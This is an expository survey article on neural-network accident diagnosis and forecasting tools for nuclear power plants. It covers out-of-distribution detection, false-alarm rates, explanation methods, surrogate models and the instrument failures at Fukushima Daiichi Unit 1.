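Most machine-learning predictors for reactors identify which event is occurring. They learn from many example accidents, so nobody has to write hundreds of rules for them. Real accidents are far too rare to provide enough examples, so engineers generate the examples with a simulator.

### How engineers build a predictor

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, used a simulator of a 1,400-megawatt pressurised water reactor to model 15 abnormal events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, a leaking pressuriser relief valve and a loss of condenser vacuum. Crews can usually correct such faults before the reactor shuts down. The researchers simulated each event at 49 evenly spaced severities, from the mildest that caused alarms or clear symptoms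 to the worst that would not soon trip the reactor. In each run they recorded 751 plant readings every second for a minute. This produced 735 training runs, and they repeated the process to produce 735 test runs.

A neural network uses layers of simple units to turn the readings into a score for each event. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to the total. The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. A training program compares the scores with the correct label, calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the error, makes them and repeats the process many times. A network that trains for too long starts to fit details peculiar to its training examples. Shin and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of the training samples and ended training when the error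 on those samples stopped falling.

The engineers then freeze the weights and test the network on data it has not seen. How they divide the data matters, because neighbouring seconds of a simulation are almost identical. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, cut 81 simulated accidents into 2,511 five-minute samples, each starting ten seconds after the one before. They split these samples, rather than whole accidents, between training and testing, so a test sample could share 290 of its 300 seconds with a training sample. This overlap makes their networks' perfect scores on familiar accidents less impressive. Shin and colleagues kept each run entirely in either the training or the test data, but their test runs still covered the same faults, at the same range of severities, on the same simulator.

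### From the first networks to the present designs

In *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, Bartlett and Uhrig (1992) trained a network on accidents from a plant's training simulator. It had to recognise normal operation and seven accidents: loss of coolant from the hot or the cold side of the loop, ejection of a control rod, loss of outside power, a steam line break, a feedwater line break and a steam generator tube leak. They reported good results and called for more research. Bartlett's doctoral dissertation on the same problem, *Nuclear power plant status diagnostics using simulated condensation*, used 27 plant readings as inputs.

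Others soon extended the idea. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using artificial neural networks* (1992) covered ten events and added a measure of confidence in each diagnosis. Basu and Bartlett (1994), in *Detecting Faults in a Nuclear Power Plant by Using Dynamic Node Architecture*, used one network to detect whether the plant was operating normally and another to identify the event if it was not.

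A network that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish a rising water level of 50% from a falling one. Recurrent networks address this by carrying a set of numbers from each moment to the next, as a kind of memory. In the simplest recurrent networks, the influence of early readings fades quickly. A type called long short-term memory (LSTM) adds adjustable gates, which control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new reading to add, and how much of the result to use in the current output. Yang and Kim (2018) applied this design to reactor accidents in *An accident diagnosis algorithm using long short-term memory*.

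Many current designs handle time differently. Shin and colleagues used a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the list of readings. They gave it each reading's current value and its change over the last five seconds. A version given only the current values still identified 98.7% of single faults, but its accuracy on pairs of simultaneous faults was 77.2%, compared with 93.5% for the full design.

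Networks can also show operators that the plant's state is changing without identifying the accident. Sirola and Talonen (2012), in *Combining Neural Methods and Knowledge-Based Methods in Accident Management*, used a self-organising map, which places similar plant states close together on a grid. In a simulated leak, a line on the screen showed the plant moving from the normal area into an area for leaks, while written rules supplied the diagnosis. The Olkiluoto plant in Finland tested the tool. Sirola and Talonen noted that very few such ideas reach real control rooms. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), a study on a working research reactor, still described widespread use as years away.

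### What the accuracy figures measure

Neural networks now routinely achieve near-perfect scores on familiar events. Santos, Claudio and Schirru reported 100% accuracy on 56,000 simulated samples from 16 operating scenarios. Shin and colleagues' network correctly identified all single-fault samples using only five seconds of history.

*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) reports a lower but more informative result. Its predictor, SCOPE, learned four kinds of accident from a public collection of simulations: loss of coolant, steam generator tube rupture, steam line break and feedwater line break. Its developer trained it five times from different random starting points. On average it identified 95.2% of 143 test accidents. Four of the versions scored at least 98%, so the fifth, which had the same design, cannot have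 scored much above 84%. An engineer who trained only one version would not know whether it was good or bad.

SCOPE needs about five minutes of readings before it can give an answer. Its 95.2% accuracy comes from a vote over all the answers in a run, so accuracy at five minutes could be lower. The developer also grouped together ruptures in different loops, so the answer "tube rupture" does not show which steam generator to close off. An answer at five minutes could have helped the crews a great deal in the harder tube rupture at Halden, but only if it identified the affected generator.

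### Why a classifier always names an accident

The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one raw score for each event in its training data. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

share of an event = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the events

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a pipe break, 2 for a tube rupture and 1 for a steam line break. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. The unrounded shares always add up to 100%, all of it assigned to accidents on the list, so the classifier cannot output "none of these".

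Softmax shares also don't measure how well the readings match any of the accidents. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 produce the same shares as 4, 2 and 1, because the shares depend only on the gaps between scores. An unfamiliar accident with readings far outside the training range could double the scores to 8, 4 and 2, which would raise the pipe break's share to 98%. A crew that sees "pipe break, 98%" could easily mistake it for a 98% chance that a pipe has broken.

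Engineers recognised this problem early. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that a classifier needs some measure of how close new data are to its training examples, which the most popular networks lacked. They used a type of network that compares each new event with stored examples and can answer "don't know" if none is close. That answer also appears in the title of their conference paper, *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ or some networks don't know*. They tried the network on simulator data for the San Onofre plant in California. The stored examples could also help explain a diagnosis, because an engineer can look at the past case that the new event resembles.

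### Detecting an unfamiliar accident

One remedy is OpenMax, a method Kim and colleagues used to add an "unknown" class to a trained network. It calculates the average raw scores for each accident in the training data and measures how far the individual examples lie from that average. For a new event, it gives each accident a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the new scores lie farther from that accident's average than almost all of its training examples. OpenMax moves that fraction of each raw score to the unknown class before applying softmax. If all three weights in the example above were 0.9, the raw scores would fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the unknown class would receive 6.3, giving it a share of 99%.

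To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of accident and withheld a third. Seven of their nine networks recognised more than 99% of the withheld samples as unknown. When the steam line break was withheld, however, the networks recognised 99.1%, 89.4% or 37.8% of the samples as unknown, depending on the activation function. All nine networks had classified the familiar accidents perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which one to avoid. The researchers also chose the setting that gave the best overall result, including on the withheld accident, which would be impossible for an accident that nobody has foreseen.

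Another remedy uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It does this well for data like its training examples and usually badly for anything else. Yang and Kim (2019), in *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, trained one on 40 loss-of-coolant accidents and 12 tube ruptures, alongside an LSTM that made the diagnosis. If the reconstruction error went above the highest value seen in training, the program displayed "Untrained Event" in place of a diagnosis. In the two test runs they published, the error stayed below this limit for a familiar pipe break and crossed it for an unfamiliar steam line break, but only in the later part of the run. Before that warning, a crew would have seen the LSTM's diagnosis keep changing.

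Engineers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But the networks all learn from the same simulator, so they may all give the same wrong answer. A substitute that takes less computation runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and SCOPE's developer included it in a comparison of methods. If one known and one unknown accident are picked at random, SCOPE's own method gives the unknown one the higher strangeness score 88% of the time. The figure was 80% for an autoencoder and at most 82% for the other methods, including the substitute for an ensemble.

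Conformal prediction sets the warning limit from data rather than guesswork. It can also produce a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) used it for railway equipment, where a list of two possible faults with 99% confidence is more useful than one doubtful answer, and an empty list suggests a new kind of fault. In March 2025, the review *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* reported no known use of the method in nuclear engineering.

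SCOPE followed in 2026. It gives each five-minute stretch of readings a strangeness score, based on the distance to similar stretches in the training data, and keeps the highest score in the run. Its developer calculated this score for 142 known accidents not used in training. To keep the false-rejection rate to at most 5%, the basic method sets the limit at the 136th lowest score, since 95% of 143 rounds up to 136. If the next known accident is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a 7 in 143 chance, or 4.9%, of scoring above the limit. SCOPE also adds a safety margin, and in the tests it wrongly rejected 3.8% of known accidents.

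The 5% guarantee covers only known accidents, so SCOPE can still miss unknown ones. At that setting, it detected about 83% of the unknown accidents in the well-represented groups. It detected nearly all cases of control rod withdrawal, control rod insertion, sudden loss of electrical load, and a break in the line that lets water out of the loop for cleaning. But it detected only 8.8% of moderator dilutions, in which the boron concentration in the loop slowly falls. When the developer removed steam line breaks from the training data, SCOPE flagged only 36% of them as unknown, probably because they resemble other accidents it was trained on.

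Stricter limits reduce detection further. With a 1% target, setting the limit with the safety margin required about 222 known accidents. Only 142 were available, so SCOPE could not set a limit and rejected nothing. Without the margin, it met the target but detected only 63% of unknown accidents.

These methods work best on events that look strange from the start and less well on unfamiliar accidents that resemble familiar ones, the kind that also misleads crews.

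### Faulty sensors and simultaneous faults

Unlike a simulator, a plant does not supply every reading every second. Sirola and Talonen describe a ten-hour recording of more than 700 signals at Olkiluoto in May 2009. They left out about 100 of the signals because of missing values or poor quality, even though the recording was not made during an accident.

*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) tested how losing one sensor affects NAMAC, which estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel in a sodium-cooled reactor from a few other readings. When its developers removed one sensor's signal, the estimate stayed steady for 10 seconds if the sensor was in the high-pressure part of the coolant system, or 20 seconds if it was elsewhere, and then began to fluctuate wildly. A sensor that drifts to a wrong but believable value is harder for a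 computer to detect than a missing signal.

An autoencoder can help to find a faulty sensor. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes one designed to show which sensors have abnormal readings and for how long. During an accident, though, correct readings are abnormal too, so the computer needs duplicate sensors or a physical model of the plant to distinguish a faulty sensor from a real problem such as a broken pipe.

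Simultaneous faults cause a different problem, because there are too many combinations to simulate. Shin and colleagues' 15 events form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Their basic network, trained only on single faults, was right on all the single-fault tests but identified both faults in only about 61% of the paired tests. When the pair included a loss of seal water to a coolant pump, it identified both faults in 25% of tests.

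They then replaced the single network with 15 smaller ones. Each outputs yes or no for one event and receives only the readings most relevant to that event, so a large fault elsewhere is less likely to hide a small one. Accuracy on pairs rose to 93.5%, again without any pairs in the training data, and was about the same when the second fault began 30 seconds after the first. Pairs with a steam generator tube leak remained the hardest, at 82.6%. This type of predictor might help with the problem at Halden, where crews had missed a small tube leak hidden by a larger one. But Shin and colleagues simulated a leak in only one steam generator, and two leaking generators would need a network for each.

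### From the simulator to the plant

*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2022) reports a test of whether networks trained on one simulator can identify accidents on another. An ordinary network scored 99.7% on its training data, which came from a simulator of a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor. On a simulator of a Korean APR1400, it identified only 7 of 30 accidents, all of them pipe breaks, and missed every tube rupture and steam line break.

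Lee and colleagues also trained a network on trends instead of exact values. They turned two minutes of each of 15 readings into a coloured graph that showed whether the reading was above or below its normal value. A pipe break lowers the pressure in both reactors, even if the exact pressures differ. This network scored slightly lower on the training data, at 96.0%, but identified 26 of the 30 accidents on the second simulator. Its four errors were all steam line breaks.

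The two simulators represent reactors of different sizes and designs, so the test was probably harder than moving from a plant's own simulator to the plant itself. But both were simplified computer models without the noise and missing signals of real instruments. The result shows that a score from one simulator can be almost worthless elsewhere, but not how much accuracy a predictor would lose in a particular plant.

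In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) worked with a real test loop heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. Their model used the last 60 seconds of measurements to forecast the next ten. They trained it on normal operation, power reductions and simulated power failures, then tested it under two unfamiliar conditions. With the model's weights frozen, its error exceeded the warning limit in 56.8% of forecasts. When software could update or replace the model during the test, subject to fixed checks, this fell to 35.8%. However, updating the model during an accident carries a risk, because it may adapt to a faulty sensor.

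Operators' actions can also take a plant outside the training data, and crews themselves find the effects of those actions hard to tell from a new fault. A network trained on simulations in which nobody touches the controls may mistake a crew's rapid cooling of the plant for a leak, or miss a real leak after the crew starts an extra pump. The diagnosis tests above did not measure this effect separately. The closest was one of Lim and colleagues' two test conditions, in which the researchers left the equipment unchanged but followed an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow. Giving the network the state of every valve and pump should help, but only if the training runs cover enough of the actions crews might take.

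### Rare accidents and false alarms

A predictor that monitors a plant continuously can also produce mostly false alarms, even if it is extremely accurate, because accidents are rare. If it checks the plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, it will produce about five false alarms a year. If the plant has one real accident in a century, the crew would get about 526 false alarms in that time and at most one true alarm. Any given alarm would have about a 0.2% chance of being real, even though 99.999% of the predictor's checks would be correct.

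An alarm would be as likely true as false only if the chance of a false alarm fell to about 1 in 53 million per check. Proving this by testing would be impractical, because engineers would need about 158 million independent checks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was this low. At one check a minute, that is 300 years of data.

The simple calculation overstates the number of separate interruptions, because checks a minute apart are not independent. One faulty sensor might cause an hour of continuous alarms, which a crew would treat as a single problem. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the screen shows anything. This filters out brief noise but delays real warnings, and it does not help with a sensor that stays faulty.

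A better solution is to use the predictor only after something else has shown that the plant is in trouble. Suppose the reactor shuts down unexpectedly once a year, one shutdown in a hundred involves an accident, and the predictor wrongly reports an accident after 1% of the others. In a century it would produce about one false report and one true one. SCOPE's developer intended it to be used this way, after a shutdown or an alarm. But the predictor then can't warn the crew before the shutdown or alarm. Minor faults like the ones Shin and colleagues studied are more common than accidents, so reports from a predictor that looks for those are more likely to be true.

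SCOPE's 3.8% rate is the share of known accidents that it wrongly treats as unknown. It cannot be used in the calculation for continuous monitoring, which requires the chance of an alarm during a normal minute. SCOPE's test data included only one run of normal operation, far too little to estimate that chance.

### Explaining a diagnosis by its inputs

A neural network computes its answer from thousands of weights with no obvious meaning rather than from readable rules. *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability* (Najar and Wang, 2024) is among the papers that propose explanations to help operators with such "black boxes". The usual kind is feature attribution, which scores each reading by how much it contributed to the result.

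A common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who worked together. Suppose a predictor gives a tube rupture a score of 10% when it has no information about the plant. With only the steam-line radiation the score is 60%, with only the steam generator's water level it is 30%, and with both it is 90%. Radiation adds 50 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the water level, so SHAP credits it with the average, 55. The water level likewise gets 25, and together they account for the full rise of 80 points.

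With 751 readings, there are far too many orders to try, so programs sample them or use shortcuts. To "remove" a reading, they commonly substitute values from other runs. This can create combinations that could never occur in a plant, such as a high flow through a closed valve, and the predictor's response to those may mean little.

SHAP shows which readings influenced the predictor, not what caused the accident. If two sensors measure nearly the same thing, SHAP may split the credit between them, and each may look unimportant. SHAP can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. If a failed radiation monitor reads high, SHAP may correctly show that the radiation reading contributed most to a diagnosis of tube rupture, even though no tube has broken. An operator might then check the monitor, but might equally take the explanation as confirmation of the diagnosis.

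### Forecasts and recommended actions

Some systems combine a predictor with other help for the crew. *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes AIDAA, a prototype for use before a reactor shuts down. A large Korean plant has about a hundred abnormal operating procedures, and AIDAA lists the most likely ones, with a confidence level for each and the number of the procedure's entry conditions that the plant meets. A high confidence level with few conditions met would suggest that the predictor is wrong. An operator can also open a SHAP explanation that shows how much each reading contributed to the prediction.

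If no procedure fits, AIDAA suggests which plant system is at fault and lists actions to restore it. It chooses these actions with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The program may find a good response that nobody has written down, but the score has to include everything that matters, and an action that works in the simulator may not work in the plant. Nelson's response tree listed the equipment that each action needed, so a crew could see why it recommended one pump over another, but reinforcement learning doesn't provide such a list.

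Another AIDAA display forecasts the readings that could trip the reactor, over the next two minutes and the next two hours, and shows the time left before a trip. Forecasting is harder after core damage, because the accident may also have destroyed many of the instruments.

NAMAC goes further in linking forecasts to recommendations. It uses several digital twins, which are computer models that follow the state of a real or simulated plant. One estimates conditions that the instruments cannot measure, and others predict the effects of different control actions. The system uses these predictions to recommend an action to the operator. Its developers demonstrated it on a simulation of an experimental American reactor that had lost part of its coolant flow. Within the range of its training data, its recommendations kept the fuel below the temperature limit. The failed-sensor test shows how fragile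 the system can be, because a bad initial estimate of the fuel temperature would affect every later forecast.

In *Proposal of a novel AI-based plant operator support system* (2024), Takaya, Seki and colleagues in Japan described an AI-based system to improve how plants manage abnormal situations. They consider it necessary to investigate risks thoroughly and prepare countermeasures in advance, and they intend the system to support operators when an abnormal situation occurs anyway. Choi and colleagues expected AIDAA to reduce operators' workload and errors, but their 2023 paper describes only its design and a prototype, with no trial by operators.

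## Fukushima, 2011, and forecasting a severe accident with failed instruments

All the advisers described so far need readings from working instruments. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, a tsunami cut power to nearly all the instruments on 11 March 2011, and the core was dangerously overheating by that evening.

### The condenser nobody could check

Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor, in which water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. After the earthquake shut the reactor down, the crew cooled it with the isolation condenser, a set of heat exchangers above the vessel. Steam rises into them, condenses and flows back by gravity, so the system needs no pump. The American Nuclear Society says the condenser holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

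The condenser started automatically but cooled the reactor faster than the rules allowed, so the operators, following procedure, turned it on and off with a valve. It was off when the tsunami arrived, 41 minutes after the earthquake. Seawater flooded the generators, switchgear and batteries, and the lights and panels in the control room went dark. The operators were not sure whether the condenser was running.

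The condenser's design made this harder to work out. If a condenser pipe breaks, valves close to stop steam escaping, and a loss of battery power triggers the same closing signal. But the valves need power to move, so how far each one closed depended on which supply failed first. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, concludes that the return valves were already shut and that the others closed fully or almost fully.

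TEPCO, the plant's owner, gives the times of what followed in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012). At 16:42 the crew briefly got a reading that put the water level above the top of the fuel. Two minutes later, a report of steam from the condenser suggested that it was working. Operators set out at 16:55 to check the plant but turned back because of another tsunami warning. They tried again at 17:19 and stopped at the entrance to the reactor building, where their radiation meter read above normal.

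At about 18:18 the lamps for two of the condenser's valves came back on and showed them closed, according to TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*. An operator opened them and saw steam, but the steam soon stopped. The crew feared that the condenser was low on water and that its tubes might break and release radioactivity, so they closed the valves again. TEPCO's later analyses indicate that the fuel was probably already uncovered and being damaged.

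The operators told the operations desk in the site's emergency centre that they had closed the valves, but the news did not reach senior managers, who still believed that the condenser was cooling Unit 1 and worried more about Unit 2. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a review by the American industry body INPO, says that such misunderstandings may have harmed decisions and priorities.

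TEPCO disagrees. It points out that the site superintendent asked about using fire engines as early as 17:12 and that workers had a water line ready by 20:50. But the reactor pressure was too high for the fire pump, and the relief valves that could have lowered it had no power. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that knowing about the condenser would not by itself have got water into the core.

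### A gauge that read metres too high

The crew also had a misleading water-level gauge. It compared the pressures in two water-filled pipes. One, the reference leg, was supposed to stay full to the same height. The other connected to the lower part of the reactor vessel, so its pressure fell as the water level dropped. The gauge showed a lower level as the difference between the two pressures grew.

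In the Investigation Committee's example, the reference leg should be at 90 kilopascals and the vessel pipe is at 60, a difference of 30. If heat boils away some of the water in the reference leg, its pressure may fall to 80. The difference is then 20, so the gauge shows a higher level even though the water in the reactor has not risen. At Unit 1, each 10 kilopascals of error added about a metre to the reading.

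Eventually the water in both pipes probably boiled down to the point where the pipes left the hot containment, and the reading stopped changing. From 12:35 on 12 March, one gauge read about 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel. The fuel was three metres tall, so this suggested that more than 40% of it was still under water, but the true level may have been below the fuel altogether.

The reading should have changed as workers pumped in water, and the fact that it didn't could have shown that it was wrong. A computer could check for this, but it would need data on how much water was reaching the reactor.

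### Fear and exhaustion

INPO's reviewers interviewed people who were at the plant during the accident. One operator could not leave the control room while the radiation dose rose by 0.01 millisieverts every three seconds, and thought "it was the end of my life". At that rate, a worker would reach Japan's normal annual limit of 50 millisieverts in about four hours.

Another worker said he sat in the dark, full of anxiety about whether his family was safe. The system for locating relatives had failed along with the region's power. Shift operators stayed on duty for three days without sleep, and some managers worked for up to 36 hours before they began to lose consciousness in their chairs. A supervisor who needed to send someone to check the condenser recognised that this was a life-and-death decision and said he was not prepared to make it.

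INPO recommended training people to make such decisions and planning for enough staff to relieve them. An adviser could have helped people this tired by keeping a record of which cooling systems were running, but it could not have made the walk to the condenser safer.

### What an adviser could have done

A computer running on the control room's power would have failed along with the panels. The safety parameter display, which regulators had required after Three Mile Island, was unavailable to the emergency centre. According to INPO, the centre's staff had never trained without the display.

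An adviser with its own batteries would still have needed readings. Workers revived some instruments by connecting batteries in series, and a few pressure gauges in the reactor building needed no electricity, but someone had to go there to read them. The adviser would have had a few values typed in by hand, including a false water level. A neural network trained on complete sets of readings from ordinary accidents could not have given a trustworthy diagnosis from those values.

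Two simpler kinds of help would have required almost no live data and could have fit on a printed card. Engineers could have drawn a rule from the wiring diagrams to warn the crew that losing battery power tends to close the condenser's valves. They could also have calculated in advance how long the fuel would stay covered without the condenser, which turned out to be roughly three hours.

Such a warning might have led managers to put Unit 1 first and look for batteries for its relief valves. TEPCO doubts there was time, since finding and connecting batteries was slow even at Unit 3, where the accident took longer to develop.

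At Unit 3, partial power also misled the crew, and it would mislead an adviser too. On 13 March, operators stopped a failing steam-driven pump because they expected to open a relief valve and switch to a fire pump. The valve's lamp was lit, so they thought the valve had enough power to open, but it did not have enough. Pressure rose quickly, and the fire pump could not inject water. The plan had seemed reasonable because the valve needed only 8.5 watts, and a 5,600-watt oil pump had been running on battery power moments before.

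The Fukushima Daini plant, about ten kilometres away, kept some outside power and most of its control-room instruments. The tsunami disabled heat removal at three of its four reactors, but managers could follow what was happening and set a clear plan. About 200 workers installed new pump motors and nine kilometres of cable in 36 hours, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March. Daini had less damage, so the comparison is not a fair test of the crews, but it suggests that protecting power and instruments would have helped more at Unit 1 than a better diagnosis program.

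### How severe-accident codes work

Engineers study accidents like this with severe-accident codes, large programs that simulate an accident from the first failure to core melt and the release of radioactive material. The best known are MAAP and MELCOR, both developed in the United States, and the European code ASTEC.

A code divides the reactor and containment into compartments and tracks the water, steam, gas and heat in each. At each small time step, it calculates how much heat the fuel gives off, how much water boils and what flows between compartments. Once the fuel is hot enough, other parts of the code calculate how the metal tubes around it react with steam to produce hydrogen and more heat, how the fuel melts and slumps, and when it breaks through the vessel. The results are the starting point for the next step.

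To advise a crew, the code has to run much faster than the accident unfolds. Forecasting 72 hours in five minutes means running 864 times faster than real time, and comparing several possible actions takes a separate run for each. In the 1990s the Halden project tried to provide this kind of help with CAMS, a computerised accident management system. Sirola and Talonen list its parts, including a check on the plant's signals, a simulator to track the plant's present state, another to predict what would follow, and a program to suggest strategies.

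Fast forecasts could still be unreliable, because the user has to enter when water injection started and stopped, how much water went in, and where the plant is leaking. At Fukushima nobody knew these things during the accident, and investigators were still revising their estimates a year later. The code also needs a model of vessel failure that is necessarily much simpler than the real process.

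The Investigation Committee thought that TEPCO's first MAAP analysis, published in May 2011, was far from reality for these reasons. A Japanese government agency cross-checked it with MELCOR that September, but used the same assumptions about water injection. Any agreement between the two analyses is therefore weak evidence that those assumptions were right. The committee warned that such results "must not be believed without question".

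### Fast substitutes for the codes

Engineers can train a neural network on thousands of runs of a simulation code to give similar answers with far less computation. Such a network is usually called a surrogate model.

ASSAS, a European project with 14 partners and a budget of about €4 million (ASNR, *ASSAS project*), set out to build a prototype severe-accident simulator around ASTEC. The partners also planned to speed up the ASTEC code with ordinary programming, such as splitting the work among processors. ASSAS (2025) describes five strategies for substitutes, aimed at different physical processes and phases of an accident. When only the slowest parts are replaced, the rest of the code keeps the results physically consistent.

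The project aims for at least real-time speed, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. That is enough for a training simulator, which only has to keep pace with the trainees, but a live forecast has to run much faster.

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network as a substitute for an entire MAAP run. They used 11,000 simulations of one accident, the loss of the system that cools the pumps and other equipment at a Korean pressurised water reactor. The network forecasts ten quantities over 72 hours, including the water level in the vessel, the temperature of the fluid leaving the core, and the pressures in the loop, steam generators and containment.

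The model takes ten sets of readings, a quarter of an hour apart, and predicts the next set. It then adds that prediction to the list, drops the oldest readings and repeats the process 279 times. Its average error was 0.3% of each quantity's range when it was given the correct earlier readings at every step, but 2.6% when it had to build on its own predictions, because early errors carried forward.

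Jeong and colleagues also scored each forecast on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with MAAP and 0 is no better than predicting each quantity's average throughout. The median over 1,100 test accidents was 0.94, but 3.2% of the forecasts scored below zero. Training the network partly on its own predictions had reduced that share from 9.7% in an earlier version.

To catch bad forecasts, the researchers measured how far the predicted readings were from those in the training runs. Of 550 test accidents, their rule accepted 202 forecasts and sent the other 348 back to MAAP. All 18 failures were among those sent back. However, the researchers had set the rule's strictness using the same accidents, so it needs testing on new ones. Across four trained versions, about 9% of the accepted forecasts failed another check, on the temperature of the fluid leaving the core, for example by getting the peak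 wrong by more than 100°C.

Even the test accidents were variations on one event at one plant, so they cannot show how the substitute would behave in a tube rupture or a total loss of power. A crew would also have trouble supplying the network's inputs, because it can enter the actions it plans but not the failures still to come. The researchers gave the network the times at which pumps and other equipment would start or stop throughout the 72 hours, taken from the MAAP run. When they froze these equipment signals at their initial values, the earlier version's median score fell from 0.90 to −4.68.

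Jeong and colleagues did not measure how much time the substitute saves. They recommend it for studying accidents in advance and state that it is not a tool for live decisions. Sending more than 60% of cases back to the slow code would be acceptable in such studies, but much less so during an accident.

### Inherited errors

These error figures compare the substitute with MAAP, not with a real accident. If MAAP predicts that a vessel will fail two hours later than it really would, a substitute that matches MAAP perfectly will also be two hours late. Checking how far a case is from the training runs cannot reveal this error, because MAAP produced all of those runs.

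A substitute trained on several codes could at least show where their results differ. But the analyses of Fukushima showed that different codes can share wrong assumptions.

The instruments introduce another error. MAAP calculates the actual water level in its simulated vessel, while Unit 1's gauge measured the pressure difference between two half-empty pipes. A substitute that treated the gauge's reading, 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, as the true level would start its forecast with far too much water. Training it on simulated gauge readings, including some from gauges whose pipes have boiled dry, would correct this particular error.

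### Guidelines, and who decides

Once the core is badly damaged, plant staff switch from the step-by-step emergency operating procedures to severe accident management guidelines, and their main aim becomes keeping radioactive material inside the containment. The guidelines describe possible actions with their benefits and drawbacks, because nobody can say in advance which will be best. For example, pumping water onto very hot fuel cools it but can also produce more hydrogen.

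More of the decisions also move out of the control room. Typically, engineers in a support centre assess the options, a senior manager chooses one, and the crew carries it out. Who has the final say varies. INPO compared American and Japanese rules for venting a boiling water reactor's containment, which means deliberately releasing gas to lower the pressure. American procedures called for venting before the pressure reached the design limit, and the shift manager could order it. Japanese guidelines required the site superintendent's permission and, after fuel damage, delayed venting until the pressure approached about twice the maximum operating value.

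Both rules involve a compromise. Waiting to vent gives people time to evacuate and may avoid a release, but high pressure makes hydrogen leak into the surrounding building and keeps low-pressure pumps from injecting water.

At Unit 1, the superintendent ordered preparations for venting at 00:06 on 12 March. TEPCO's president and the government had approved venting by about 01:30. Workers then had to find a way to open the valves without power, and high radiation stopped them from opening one by hand. Venting did not succeed until about 24 hours after the accident began, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor building soon afterwards.

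A forecast of containment pressure with and without venting could have helped these managers, who had hours to consider it and engineers who could question it. This is a better use for a severe-accident code than advising operators who have minutes. The managers would still have had to weigh a certain release now against a possibly larger one later, and the forecast would not have helped workers open the valves.

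### Designs that need no action for days

Another answer to human error is to build reactors that do not need quick decisions. The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse and now running in China and the United States, uses gravity, natural circulation and stored water to cool the core. Its designers intend it to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or AC power, far longer than the 30-minute rule allows.

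The case for such passive designs is strong. A passive system can protect the core even if the crew has misunderstood the accident because, unlike an adviser, it does not rely on the crew to act. It also gives exhausted people time to rest and outside help time to arrive.

But Unit 1's isolation condenser was also a passive system. Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues, in *Research on passive cooling system with isolation condenser*, found conditions under which it could have removed the decay heat. It failed because its valves were shut. Designers can make valves open for cooling when power fails, but the same valve may need to close if a pipe breaks, so they have to decide which danger matters more.

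Natural circulation also drives water with much less force than a pump, so trapped gas or a partly closed valve can stop the flow. Operators may switch a passive system off, rightly or wrongly, and someone has to refill its tanks after a few days. Most of the world's reactors are older designs that owners cannot rebuild with passive systems. For those plants, a battery-powered instrument that shows whether the condenser's valves are open would be a far cheaper improvement.

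## Trials of modern advisers with operators at simulators

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive to borrow from a plant. Idaho National Laboratory had nine of them try its Computerized Operator Support System (COSS), but its researchers thought performance measurements from so few people had limited value. Other teams measured performance, but mostly with students. The Halden project measured the performance of licensed crews, but it tested computerised procedures rather than a program that diagnoses faults.

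### Nine licensed operators in Idaho

The developers of COSS wanted it to catch faults early enough for the crew to correct them without shutting the reactor down. COSS depends on PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory that checks whether instrument readings are consistent with the conservation of mass and energy. If more water enters a pipe than leaves it, for example, PRO-AID can infer a leak before any reading reaches its alarm limit. COSS then highlights the suspect equipment on a diagram, recommends a response and displays the procedure. Operators who saw an early demonstration, described in *Computerized operator support system* (2015), expected COSS to be an effective aid.

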